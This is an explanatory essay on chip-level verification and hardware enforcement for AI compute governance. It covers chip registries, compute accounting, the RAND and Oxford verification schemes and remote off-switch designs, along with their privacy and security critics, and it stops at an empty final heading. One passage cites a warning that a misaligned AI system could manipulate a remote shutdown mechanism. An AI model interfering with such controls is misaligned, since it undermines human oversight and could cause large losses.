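# The Case for Chip-Level Verification in AI Compute Governance, and Its Critics

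## Why researchers see AI chips as the point where AI can be governed

Modern AI systems are mathematical models that learn from data. A model's internal numbers, called weights, start out close to random. During training, software feeds the model enormous quantities of text, images or other data and gradually adjusts the weights until the output improves. Anyone who has the weights can then run the model to answer questions or carry out tasks, which is called inference. Training and inference involve more arithmetic than ordinary processors can do in any useful time, so developers use AI chips, which are high-end data-centre processors that work together in clusters of thousands. "Compute" means both the computing power these chips supply and the hardware itself.

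Compute has two measures that are easy to confuse. A cluster has a speed, in operations per second, where one operation (or FLOP) is a single arithmetic step. A training run has a size, which is the total number of operations it took. Speed multiplied by time gives a ceiling on size. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in that research group's directory of data centres, puts one Chinese site at 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second. Running flat out, the site would need about a week to perform 10^26 operations. That is the compute threshold above which a US executive order of 2023 obliged developers to tell the government about a training run. (Real runs use only part of a chip's peak speed and take longer, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.)

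Compute governance means using control over compute, or information about it, to shape how people develop and use AI. Examples include export controls on chips and public subsidies for university computing. Chip-level verification is narrower. Its proponents want security features in AI chips, or devices attached to them, that would let an outsider check whether the chips' owner is following a rule. Verification differs from enforcement, which means preventing, stopping or punishing a breach.

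### The 2024 paper and its argument

Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the fullest case for compute as the place to intervene in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its nineteen authors came from OpenAI (which five listed as an affiliation), the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI, a research institute), the universities of Cambridge, Oxford, Toronto and Montreal, and elsewhere. They did not all endorse every claim, and they differed widely over which of the paper's policy ideas, if any, would be desirable. In a plain-language summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues raised the worry that such a paper might favour AI developers, and called that suspicion healthy.

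The argument starts from how much compute the most capable models need. Over the thirteen years before the paper, the compute used for notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million, doubling roughly every six months. The computation a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers made up the difference by spending more and building larger clusters. They had reason to, because researchers had found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's general performance improves smoothly as its training compute grows.

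Scaling laws predict a model's general performance much better than its particular skills, which can appear suddenly. Some specialised models also need little compute. Heim and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. Compute is therefore a rough guide to how powerful a general-purpose model is, but it poorly predicts the danger of a narrow one. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability.

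Researchers also argue that regulators can control compute in a way that is impossible with the other ingredients of AI. Sastry and colleagues name four properties of compute that make this possible.

Compute is *detectable*. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking, and sits in an industrial building that needs permits and a power supply. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, show that an outsider can use commercial satellite images to estimate how many chips a data center holds. They measured the cooling units at Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and used that figure to estimate the electrical power and then the number of chips. They excluded one zone because it had too few cooling towers for AI servers, and they identified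 which buildings were running from blurred fan blades and a plume of water vapour.

The method has limits. Their 90% interval for the site's capacity runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips that would match its peak speed), so the upper bound is almost four times the lower. Published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity vary even more, by a factor of 15, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). Satellite images also don't show what a chip is computing, as Sastry and colleagues concede. Finding a data centre does not reveal which models it holds, or even whether it is doing AI work, and a determined owner might hide one underground or inside another industrial plant.

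Compute is also *excludable*. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and while one person is using its capacity nobody else can. Data, algorithms and trained models are harder to restrict because anyone with a copy can make another at almost no cost. The paper's example is the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. Chips are *quantifiable* too. An inspector can count them and look up their speed, memory and communication bandwidth, whereas nobody has a good way to measure the talent of a research team. Lastly, chips have a *concentrated supply chain*, in which one or a few companies dominate several steps. The paper rates compute "high" on all four properties and rates no other input "high" on any of them. These ratings are judgements, but the contrast between a physical object and a computer file hardly depends on them.

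Most law waits for a product to reach the market and then punishes harmful use. Researchers who favour governing AI through chips expect rules on deployment too, but they argue for regulating development as well, because deployment rules would not be enough against the most severe risks. First, nobody could find every deployment. A single copy of a model runs on fairly little compute, and its weights can spread through open release or be stolen by criminals and hostile states, whom legal penalties hardly deter. Second, the harm need not be proportionate to the size or sensitivity of the deployment. If one user gets a model to design a dangerous pathogen, the design can travel anywhere. A model that a company uses only internally could also do damage before any product rule applied to it.

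The paper concludes that regulators must also watch development, and that compute is the easiest input to watch. It compares this with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which controls precursor chemicals as well as finished weapons, and an appendix draws a longer comparison with uranium. The paper says little about one consequence of the theft argument, which is that overseeing training helps only before the weights leak. After that, compute governance can still find the largest users, but it has little control over the small ones.

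### Three capacities and twelve mechanisms

What could a government do with this leverage? The paper groups the possibilities under three capacities and illustrates each with four mechanisms.

| Capacity | Meaning | Illustrative mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Knowing who develops and uses advanced AI, and how | Estimate capabilities from public information about compute; require reports of large training runs; keep an international registry of AI chips; monitor workloads while preserving privacy |
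| Allocation | Influencing who gets compute, and for what | Favour beneficial AI projects; spread compute within and between countries; change the overall pace of progress; build a joint international project |
| Enforcement | Preventing or answering breaches of the rules | Limit how many chips can link together; enforce rules remotely through hardware; require several parties to approve risky training runs; enforce norms digitally |

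Hardware verification has a modest place in this scheme because most of the twelve mechanisms need no new chip features. A government can demand reports, keep a registry or subsidise a university without changing the chips. Special hardware matters mainly for monitoring workloads (the computations a chip or cluster runs) and for enforcement.

In the paper's sketch of remote enforcement, a small co-processor on the chip holds a digital certificate that carries a regulator's cryptographic signature and must be renewed periodically. If the certificate expires, the chip stops or slows down. The same kind of hardware could also produce an attestation, a signed statement about the chip's identity, its software or what it has run, that a regulator could check remotely. Hardware is appealing because it is harder to tamper with than software and stays with the chip wherever it goes and whoever owns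 it.

Sastry and colleagues called "technically-enabled enforcement" of this kind "highly speculative", described its feasibility and robustness as unproven, and offered their examples as directions for research. "Highly speculative" referred to enforcement. Checking what a chip has done requires less of the hardware than making it refuse to work, although both depend on the chip being secure against an owner who wants to cheat. Researchers at RAND, Oxford and other institutions have since developed these ideas into a separate research programme, aimed mainly at agreements between rival states. Their reason is that satellites and sales records can show roughly how many chips a country has, but a treaty on AI training would also depend on what those chips are doing.

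### How concentrated the supply chain is now

The paper's market figures, which are now dated, showed a supply chain in which one company dominated each of three stages. ASML, a Dutch company, was the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. TSMC of Taiwan had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020. Nvidia designed over 90% of the graphics processors in data centres.

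Nvidia's position has changed most, though how much depends on what is counted. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of total AI compute, with Google's and Amazon's making up much of the rest. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) also gives about three-fifths. But *英伟达，"护城河"遭围攻* (2026), on the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts Nvidia at about 90% of the market for AI accelerators. The higher figure probably covers chips for sale, while the lower ones include those that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, largely because of its own chips. Google and Amazon have begun selling their designs to outsiders, and The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* describes buyers turning to Nvidia's rivals even before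 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026.

This makes chip-level verification harder, but still possible. In 2024, a scheme could have covered most of the market if one designer had added the necessary features. Now several designers would have to add them, but all are large American companies that a single government can regulate.

Concentration shows less sign of easing further down the supply chain. Google, Amazon and AMD compete with Nvidia in chip design, but they too rely on TSMC to make their leading chips. TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. This memory is also a bottleneck, though the paper's headline list left it out. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate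 its production.

The best evidence that these bottlenecks still constrain chipmakers comes from Huawei, the Chinese company with the strongest motive to get round them. Epoch AI reports that Huawei remains stuck on manufacturing processes of the 5 to 7 nanometre class, as one would expect of a chipmaker without ASML's best machines. In 2026, Nvidia's usable supply of high-bandwidth memory is 73 times Huawei's. Epoch AI expects that gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese memory production grows, by which point the weaker performance of each chip would limit Huawei more than its memory supply. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of the memory that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Chinese manufacturers could beat these forecasts, but the margin is wide.

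Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated. According to Epoch AI, the US companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This concentration helps US regulators far more than it helps the parties to a treaty, since each side would mainly want to check the other's chips.

### A separate Chinese supply chain

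Concentration among suppliers gives leverage only over buyers who depend on them, and using that leverage gives those buyers a reason to stop buying. Sastry and colleagues list this "decoupling" among the weaknesses of compute governance and report disagreement about it. Some observers took Huawei's 7-nanometre phone chip of 2023 as a sign that American export controls were speeding up China's move to independence. Others replied that China had been working towards independence long before the October 2022 controls. Still others argued that the United States had acted too early and should have kept China reliant on supply chains that democracies dominate.

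Later evidence partly supports both sides of the argument over causes. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a US House committee that China is pursuing a "full-stack approach" that runs from chips to applications. A policy that broad has motives beyond export controls, but the controls have clearly shaped it. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Ascend and Kunpeng progress* describes how buyers in China are increasingly ordered to use Chinese chips, and how Huawei makes up for weaker processors by linking many of them into large, tightly coupled systems. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to improve a great deal by 2030 but think it is unlikely to catch up, because the controls limit what it most needs to grow.

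Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's Horinger campus runs about 105,000 of the company's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to some 81,000 H100s. That makes it one of the largest AI data centres in China, with about 7% of the capacity of the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. The comparison covers only two sites, so it is weak evidence about national totals. It also measures a relative gap, while rules on training usually set an absolute threshold. Such a rule could easily apply to a cluster capable of 10^26 operations in a few weeks, even if the cluster is much smaller than Colossus 2.

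Chinese developers are using Huawei's Ascend chips commercially. In December 2026, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published the software it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips and said the system already handles substantial production traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The statement concerns inference, so it does not show that DeepSeek can train its best models without Nvidia, and the same software also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Still, a verification feature in American chips would not cover work that runs on Ascend chips. Covering that work would require Huawei to build a similar feature into its own chips or Chinese data centres to accept monitoring devices next to them, and neither is likely without Beijing's consent.

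## How AI chips could be used to check an international agreement

Nuclear arms control worked partly because inspectors had something to count. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated arms limits with the Soviet Union for the United States, and the political scientist Graham Allison doubted that AI would offer the same advantage. They wrote that warheads are physical objects, whereas "AI is digital", advances in people's minds and in laboratories, and is hard for outsiders to observe in use. They still called for the American and Chinese presidents to discuss AI arms control and, in the longer run, for an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes.

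Proponents of chip-level verification reply that although a model may be digital, the hardware that produces it is physical. Sastry and colleagues, who quote Kissinger and Allison in a footnote, answer them implicitly by describing chips as detectable and countable. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue more directly in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical. They also reject the idea that digital things are inherently harder to check, because the internet already relies on cryptography for verification worldwide.

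The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, calls it a category error to apply the "count-and-cap" logic of arms control to AI, because AI is a general-purpose capability rather than a class of weapon. This criticism applies most strongly to a treaty that only limits how many chips each side may own. Most researchers in this field want to check what the chips compute, which avoids some of the criticism but gives inspectors a much harder job.

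### Why rivals might agree to be checked

Suppose two governments would each accept a rule requiring safety tests before the release of powerful models if the other did too. Testing takes time, so if either government suspects the other of skipping the tests, it will be tempted to skip them too, and both end up worse off than under the rule. Harack and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma and argue that verification can make a deal possible when trust alone is not enough. They cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which became possible after negotiators found new ways to verify missiles.

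A country that restrains its AI industry alone may not even become safer. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the US research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out that such a country would weaken its own industry and still face the dangers of a rival's careless AI. They cite American legislators who opposed safety rules because they feared falling behind China, and describe a similar retreat in Beijing. These examples show that rivalry affects policy, but not that verification would change anyone's vote, since lawmakers also hear from companies that dislike regulation for other reasons.

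Secrecy can also speed up a race. During the Cold War, mistaken estimates of Soviet missile numbers created pressure for a larger American programme. Sastry and colleagues think unexplained investment in compute could have the same effect.

Proponents want verification hardware ready before a crisis makes governments ask for it, even if neither Washington nor Beijing wants a treaty today. Baker and colleagues note that frightened governments can cooperate quickly, as they did after the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Engineers could not design, test and install the hardware that quickly.

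### The comparison with uranium

Sastry and colleagues are more encouraged by the nuclear precedent than Kissinger and Allison are. Uranium ore becomes yellowcake, which enrichment turns into reactor fuel or, if it continues, bomb material. Similarly, chipmakers turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to turn data into models. In this comparison, an AI chip is like a centrifuge and a data centre is like an enrichment plant.

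Nuclear inspectors rely heavily on records of who produces material, where it goes and how people use it, which they check through site visits, serial numbers and remote monitoring. They watch enrichment capacity closely because it determines "breakout time", the shortest time in which a state could make enough material for one weapon. A comparable measure for a computing cluster is the time it would need to perform a given number of operations. Huawei's Horinger site, for example, would need a week for 10^26. Chips may be easier to track at the source than nuclear goods, because some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company, while each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

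Sastry and colleagues admit that the comparison between chips and uranium has limits. Chips emit no radiation, so border officials cannot detect them the way they detect uranium, and inspectors cannot use emissions to determine what they are made of. Enriched uranium also has a narrower range of uses than a capable AI model.

The biggest problem with the nuclear comparison is that people can copy models. A state that obtains a bomb design still has to produce the uranium or plutonium, but someone who obtains a model's released weights can skip training, the step inspectors would be watching. One undetected training run could therefore harm an AI treaty more than one diverted batch of uranium would harm a nuclear treaty. Nuclear controls also took decades to develop, mostly in response to crises, and North Korea still evaded them. Kissinger and Allison thought AI was moving too fast for negotiations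 that long.

### Registering chips and logging their work

The simplest mechanism is a chip registry. Manufacturers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of an AI chip, and auditors would compare the registry with the chips they found. Each chip would carry an identifier that is hard to forge, perhaps based on a physical "fingerprint" of the device. Sastry and colleagues think secret production would be difficult because advanced chip factories are hard to build. Auditors could also look for under-reporting by monitoring factory equipment or purchases of materials.

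A registry would show who holds how much compute. It would have to find chips sold before it opened, and it could not show what any of them were doing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to fill that gap. (Chinchilla is a language model that Google's DeepMind trained in 2022.)

Under Shavit's proposal, built-in software on each AI chip would occasionally log a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, which inspectors could later retrieve. The developer would keep a "training transcript", a record of the data, settings and intermediate results detailed enough to show how the training run produced those weights. Inspectors would then check that each snapshot matched a declared run and that the run followed the rules. They would use a directory of chip owners to find the chips, and the directory would also make it hard for anyone to amass untracked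 ones. The system would not cover consumer devices.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one, because a large training run leaves traces on many chips. If a country had a million AI chips and used 1,000 of them in a forbidden run, inspectors who checked 3,000 at random would have about a 5% chance (0.999^3000) of missing all the chips involved. If the run had used 10,000 chips, a sample of 300 would give about the same chance.

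That calculation is valid only if the logs are genuine. Someone able to alter a chip's software could erase the evidence, and someone able to invent a plausible transcript could pass off a forbidden run as a permitted one. Shavit defined the problem of proving that a transcript is genuine but left it unsolved.

### RAND's framework and its six layers

Baker and colleagues extend the scheme beyond logs on chips. They consider "large-scale" activity, meaning work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months, and distinguish between declared and undeclared work. An inspector must confirm that the work a state declares happened as described and complied with the rules. The inspector must also rule out secret use of known data centres and the existence of hidden ones.

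A violator needs to defeat only one of these four checks and will choose the weakest. A nearly perfect test of declared models is little use if a hidden cluster would probably go unnoticed. Baker and colleagues therefore look for several independent ways, which they call layers, to carry out all four checks.

| Layer | What it could show | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | Which code and data produced a model or an output, and whether the chip did other work | Tamper-resistant chips whose design the inspecting side can trust |
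| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips or servers fits the declared work | Devices that both sides have vetted, and traffic that they can read |
| Analog sensors | Whether power use and other physical readings fit the declared work | Sensors in data centres, and trusted computers to re-run samples |
| Whistleblower programmes | Breaches that employees know about and choose to report | Regular, safe contact with inspectors, and protection or rewards |
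| Staff interviews | Breaches that employees reveal by accident or through inconsistent accounts | Access to staff, and agreed limits on the questions |
| National intelligence | Breaches of any kind, including hidden sites | Capable spy agencies, and evidence that other states will believe |

The on-chip layer would give the clearest view. It depends on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could then record the chip's work and sign an attestation with a key that the owner cannot read. Ideally, the chip would also use confidential computing, which hides data from the machine's operator and lets outsiders check what code is running. An inspector could then test a model without seeing its weights, and the developer could not see the test and prepare for it. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have all built or announced versions of confidential computing.

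Under chip-level verification, the same chip would do the work and report on it. A government that distrusts the chip's manufacturer has little reason to trust the report, and engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in the silicon after production. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

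Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because engineers can keep them simple and add them to existing data centres. A network tap would log a random sample of the data moving through a cluster, and trusted computers would compare the sample with the declared work. Tapping all the traffic between chips would require redesigning advanced networking hardware, some of which is packaged with the chips.

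Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a proposal by James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues, would place a "guarantee processor" beside an AI chip to check the data going in and out. Rival governments could both examine the processor's open-source design, and they could change the rules it checks without replacing the AI chip. Early versions of the proposal also had the processor block forbidden work, so it would enforce rules as well as verify compliance. Baker and colleagues report that funders granted $4.1 million for flexHEG research in 2024 and announced a further $2–10 million for hardware-enabled mechanisms generally in 2025. These are small sums for devices that might have to go into millions of servers.

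The three layers based on people need no new technology. They work because frontier AI takes a large staff. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. Tampering with chips or sensors would also take people, any of whom might reveal it. But a state could restrict a violation to a small, closely watched group, and if AI systems did more of the engineering, fewer people would witness the violation.

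RAND concludes that a state could probably get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until researchers make substantial progress, and that only the layers based on people could offer some assurance at short notice. If so, a treaty signed in 2025 would have relied mainly on informants and spies, with chips as supporting evidence.

### A worked example of compute accounting

Analog sensors would support compute accounting, in which the inspector estimates how much computing a data centre could have done and checks whether the declared work adds up to that total.

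Take a data centre with 20,000 chips, each capable of 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, which is about the speed of an H100. Suppose that the chips average 30% of that speed for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

20,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.30 × 7,776,000 ≈ 4.6 × 10^25 operations.

If the owner declares work amounting to 3 × 10^25 operations, they must explain the other 1.6 × 10^25, which is what about 7,000 of the chips would have done over the whole period.

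This result depends on the assumed figure of 30%, which engineers call utilisation. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. If the true figure were 20%, the chips would have performed about 3.1 × 10^25 operations, and almost all of them would be accounted for. At 40%, the unexplained amount would be 3.2 × 10^25 operations, double the amount at 30%.

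Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to narrow the range. An inspector could calculate how many chip-hours the declared work would have taken on an efficiently run cluster and compare that with the hours the chips were active. The inspector could also estimate the number of operations performed from power meter readings, although energy per operation varies with the task and the temperature. Or the inspector could check whether power use over time matches the pattern that the declared work should produce.

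Each method can wrongly implicate an honest operator or miss a cheat. Training software often repeats calculations because that can be quicker than fetching stored results, so an honest operator may have performed more operations than the finished model seems to require. An inspector who assumes very high efficiency will accuse operators who are merely inefficient. A cheat could pad the declared code with useless instructions to make it account for more computing than it needed. For these reasons, Baker and colleagues think off-chip methods suit agreements that can tolerate sizeable errors. Agreements can tolerate less error as algorithms improve, because each unexplained operation can then achieve more.

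If 1.6 × 10^25 operations were unexplained, the two sides would start arguing before anyone had proved a violation. The inspector might ask for clarification, then for more detailed logs, then for a temporary shutdown. An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, argues that AI verification becomes self-defeating at this point, because every extra assurance may expose strategic secrets, while protecting those secrets leaves more doubt, which domestic opponents can use to demand further checks.

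### Oxford's neutral data centre

Harack and colleagues designed their scheme to address this conflict between transparency and security. In the inspected country's data centres, trusted hardware would produce cryptographic commitments to the code, data and models in use. A commitment is a short string that reveals nothing about a file but lets its owner prove later that the file has not changed. The owner would then send the files to a neutral data centre that both sides had jointly built and secured. Computers there would confirm that the files matched the commitments, run the inspectors' secret tests, and release only the results.

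The commitments could come from confidential-computing features on existing chips or from new verification devices in the network. Harack and colleagues think the two could run in parallel, so that a flaw in one would not compromise the other. Either way, both governments would have to inspect the hardware and keep monitoring it, because a single unrecorded connection could carry hidden work.

They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions: developers can split training across many small data centres, algorithms improve quickly, and a treaty may have to cover secret military and intelligence work. Even so, they conclude that states could verify rules on data-centre computing after five years of serious effort, though not at the time of writing.

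The two reports differ most over existing chips. Harack and colleagues think confidential computing could offer a quick start, though they want more research on whether it can withstand sophisticated attacks. Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable. Both are more hopeful about separate devices than about new on-chip features. Harack and colleagues say that such devices might take only several months of focused work to design and deploy, while a new feature would take years to reach a meaningful share of chips. They also acknowledge that the difficulty, cost and timing of the network version at scale are still open questions, so their five-year figure is an informed judgement about a system that hasn't been built.

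### One set of tools, from safety tests to a halt

Much of this verification system would be the same whatever rule the parties chose. Inspectors always need to identify the models, data and code a state has used, and can then run the test the agreement requires.

Under a rule requiring safety tests before deployment, inspectors would test the declared model and confirm that the version in service was the one that passed. Under a benefit-sharing deal, records of which version was in service could also show that a country had received access to the promised model and not a weaker substitute. Limits on military AI would be harder to check because systems below the large-scale threshold may be enough for narrow military tasks. All of these agreements need good rules as well as good inspection, because a model can satisfy a limit on training operations or pass a particular test and still be dangerous.

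The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, wants a far stricter agreement that would halt the development of more capable systems internationally. Aaron Scher of MIRI co-wrote the Oxford report, so supporters of a halt are working on the same tools as researchers with milder rules in mind.

If a halt meant turning clusters off, power meters would provide much of the evidence at known sites. If it let companies keep running existing models, inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference. Sastry and colleagues suggest looking at network traffic, since a cluster serving customers needs a constant internet connection while a training cluster usually reads data stored nearby. Baker and colleagues consider this kind of broad classification useful but too coarse to verify compliance alone. Inspectors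 could also look for new models with better performance and a suspicious training history.

A halt would depend most heavily on finding undeclared work, and verifiers would have to keep finding it as chips and algorithms improved. Baker and colleagues doubt that any system could indefinitely stop violations that use a fixed amount of compute. They see verification as a way to gain time for defences. Governments could extend that time by restricting chip production, but at considerable cost. Verification therefore suits a temporary halt better than a permanent one.

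At least one government body has tried part of this technology. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute ran a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, using confidential computing to run safety evaluations without exposing confidential material. The pilot tested this only between cooperating partners, and a treaty between rivals would need it to work even when a participant has a reason to cheat.

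## What critics say about privacy, remote shutdown and abuse of power

With verification alone, people decide how to respond to a breach, and the chips keep running in the meantime. Some researchers would go further and build chips that cannot break certain rules, or that stop working unless an authority keeps approving them. Critics object most strongly to this kind of enforcement, but they often raise the same objections to proposals that would only check what chips are doing.

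### How a chip could enforce a rule

The bluntest design limits how chips connect. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so Sastry and colleagues suggest letting each chip communicate at full speed within a pre-approved group and only slowly with anything outside it. A small group could still run many finished models, but it could not efficiently train a very large one. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND developed a version called the "fixed set" in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (January 2024). They were looking for features that might make it safe to export chips that US rules would otherwise block.

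Nobody has to contact the chips after the sale, so a fixed set doesn't let anyone shut them down remotely or collect information from them. But it cannot distinguish a dangerous training run from a harmless job of the same size. It would also become less effective if developers learned to train large models over slow connections.

RAND's other design, offline licensing, does depend on continued approval. It resembles the renewable certificate that Sastry and colleagues sketched, but each licence would cover a limited amount of computing. The owner could load the licence onto the chip without connecting the chip to the internet. Sastry and colleagues see an advantage over ordinary export controls, which target whole countries because governments cannot see how buyers use their chips. With licences, a regulator could allow the sale and block only certain uses.

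A licence check in one security processor creates a single point of failure. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) instead proposes spreading the check across thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block would control a simple operation the chip needs, such as addition or routing data.

When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to whoever authorises use. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so an old licence cannot be reused. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the logic it controls. Petrie made "off" the default because nobody can reliably send a shutdown signal to a shielded chip in an unknown location.

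The blocks would take up little room. Checking a signature needs about 9,000 logic gates, or just under 40,000 transistors at four per gate. Ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the chip. For many critics, the most important question is who would authorise use. Petrie leaves this open, but mentions domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement.

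One answer is to share the power. Sastry and colleagues propose that a risky training run could start only after several parties, perhaps a regulator, an auditor and an international body, had signed it cryptographically. They compare this to the locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one authorised person. The drawback is that any one party could also block a useful run. The signatories would also need details of the run to judge it, and some of those would be trade secrets.

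### Surveillance and trade secrets

Privacy objections mostly concern verification, because the whole purpose of workload monitoring is to tell an outsider something.

Sastry and colleagues concede much of the objection. Nearly every part of life now involves computing, so records of computing can expose private matters, and reports from cloud providers could reveal what their customers are doing. Companies have secrets to protect too. AI developers increasingly withhold how much compute their main models took, because a rival could use the figure to work out how much it had to spend to catch up. Data-centre operators often say little about where their largest sites are and how much compute they hold. A regulator's collection of all this information would be an attractive target for spies, and a leak could speed up the AI race that the rules are meant to slow.

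The first of the paper's five proposed guardrails is to exclude consumer devices, small-scale AI computing and chips not intended for AI. The paper estimates that AI chips made up under 1% of high-end chips in 2022 and about 1 in 400,000 of all chips. This narrow scope is a good answer to fears of a government monitor in every laptop, but a weaker one to concerns about personal data, because people's conversations with chatbots often run on the data-centre chips that the rules would cover.

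The second guardrail is to use privacy-preserving methods. In the strictest version, the inspector would learn only whether the chips' owner had followed the rule.

How much a one-bit report reveals depends on the rule being checked. Reporting whether a training run exceeded 10^26 operations reveals little, but a government could censor people by checking whether a model learned from banned political writing, which also takes only one bit to report. Owners would therefore need to know the rule and be able to confirm that the hardware tests nothing else. A disputed report would also lead to the same demands for logs as a gap in compute accounting.

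### Who would hold the switch

Adam Thierer, a technology-policy analyst at the R Street Institute, and Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, warned in 2023 against central control over computing. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard argued that restricting who may develop powerful models would concentrate power in the few organisations still allowed to do so, and that governments should regulate how people use AI instead. Thierer has long defended "permissionless" innovation, meaning that people can try new things without first asking officials for permission.

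Sastry and colleagues cite both men and accept that the danger is serious. Centralised power has often suppressed dissent, entrenched inequality and led to bad economic decisions, and large companies might capture the regulator. Permissionless computing has also helped the digital economy grow to about a tenth of American GDP. A threshold that affects only a few companies today could cover much of the industry as ordinary projects use more compute.

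Three of the guardrails respond to these worries: governments should use compute controls only for risks where acting after the harm would be too late, periodically revisit which technologies they control, and attach substantive limits and procedural safeguards to every control. All three depend on governments restraining themselves, and chips cannot verify whether a regulator has given a company a fair hearing. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the licensing keys. That would stop a thief or a rogue official from acting alone, but would do little against a government that could give orders to all the keyholders.

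The objection is much stronger against enforcement than against verification. Information also gives a government power, but officials who learn of a breach still have to fine the company or take it to court, and the company can contest the case while its chips run. Under licensing, the chips stop if the regulator does nothing, and the owner has to argue to have them turned back on.

A 2024 essay in the STAIR Journal raises a related concern, the loss of hardware freedom. People who buy a machine usually expect to decide what it runs and to keep using it even if the seller no longer approves. Under Petrie's design, the chips would become useless if the authoriser lost its keys, a risk he would reduce by keeping backups in several places. Excluding consumer hardware protects gamers, who do not need to link thousands of chips, but not necessarily a university that owns a cluster. Verification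 takes away less of this freedom because owners can still run anything, although others may find out what they ran.

### New security weaknesses

In August 2025, Nvidia published a statement by its chief security officer, David Reber, titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* Reber argued that any built-in way for outsiders to disable or control a chip is a vulnerability that hackers and hostile states would try to exploit. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group, has also warned that required chip features could create new weaknesses.

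Nvidia has a commercial reason to resist new requirements, but supporters of compute governance share the concern. Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals, or even a misaligned AI system, could manipulate a remote shutdown mechanism, which could cause large financial losses and in some cases endanger people. They think such a mechanism may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

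*Secure, Governable Chips*, published in January 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, answered the charge of back doors in advance. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote that governing chips requires neither secret monitoring nor back doors, and they favoured privacy-preserving operating licences. A known licensing system differs from a back door, but Reber's objection to kill switches also applies to switches that everyone knows about, because attackers can target those too.

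Petrie tries to limit the damage. The main version of his security block stores only a public key, so taking a chip apart would reveal no secret. Different batches of chips could use different signing keys, so a thief who stole one key could not unlock them all. Each licence could last for days, giving operators time to restore a broken connection, but an operator who broke the rules could also keep using a chip for the days left on its licence.

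A compromised verification feature might leak data or produce a false report, but a compromised off-switch might shut down many data centres at once, including ones that hospitals or banks rely on. Security is therefore a reason for caution about both, but a much stronger reason to avoid enforcement unless the danger is extreme.

### The Chip Security Act

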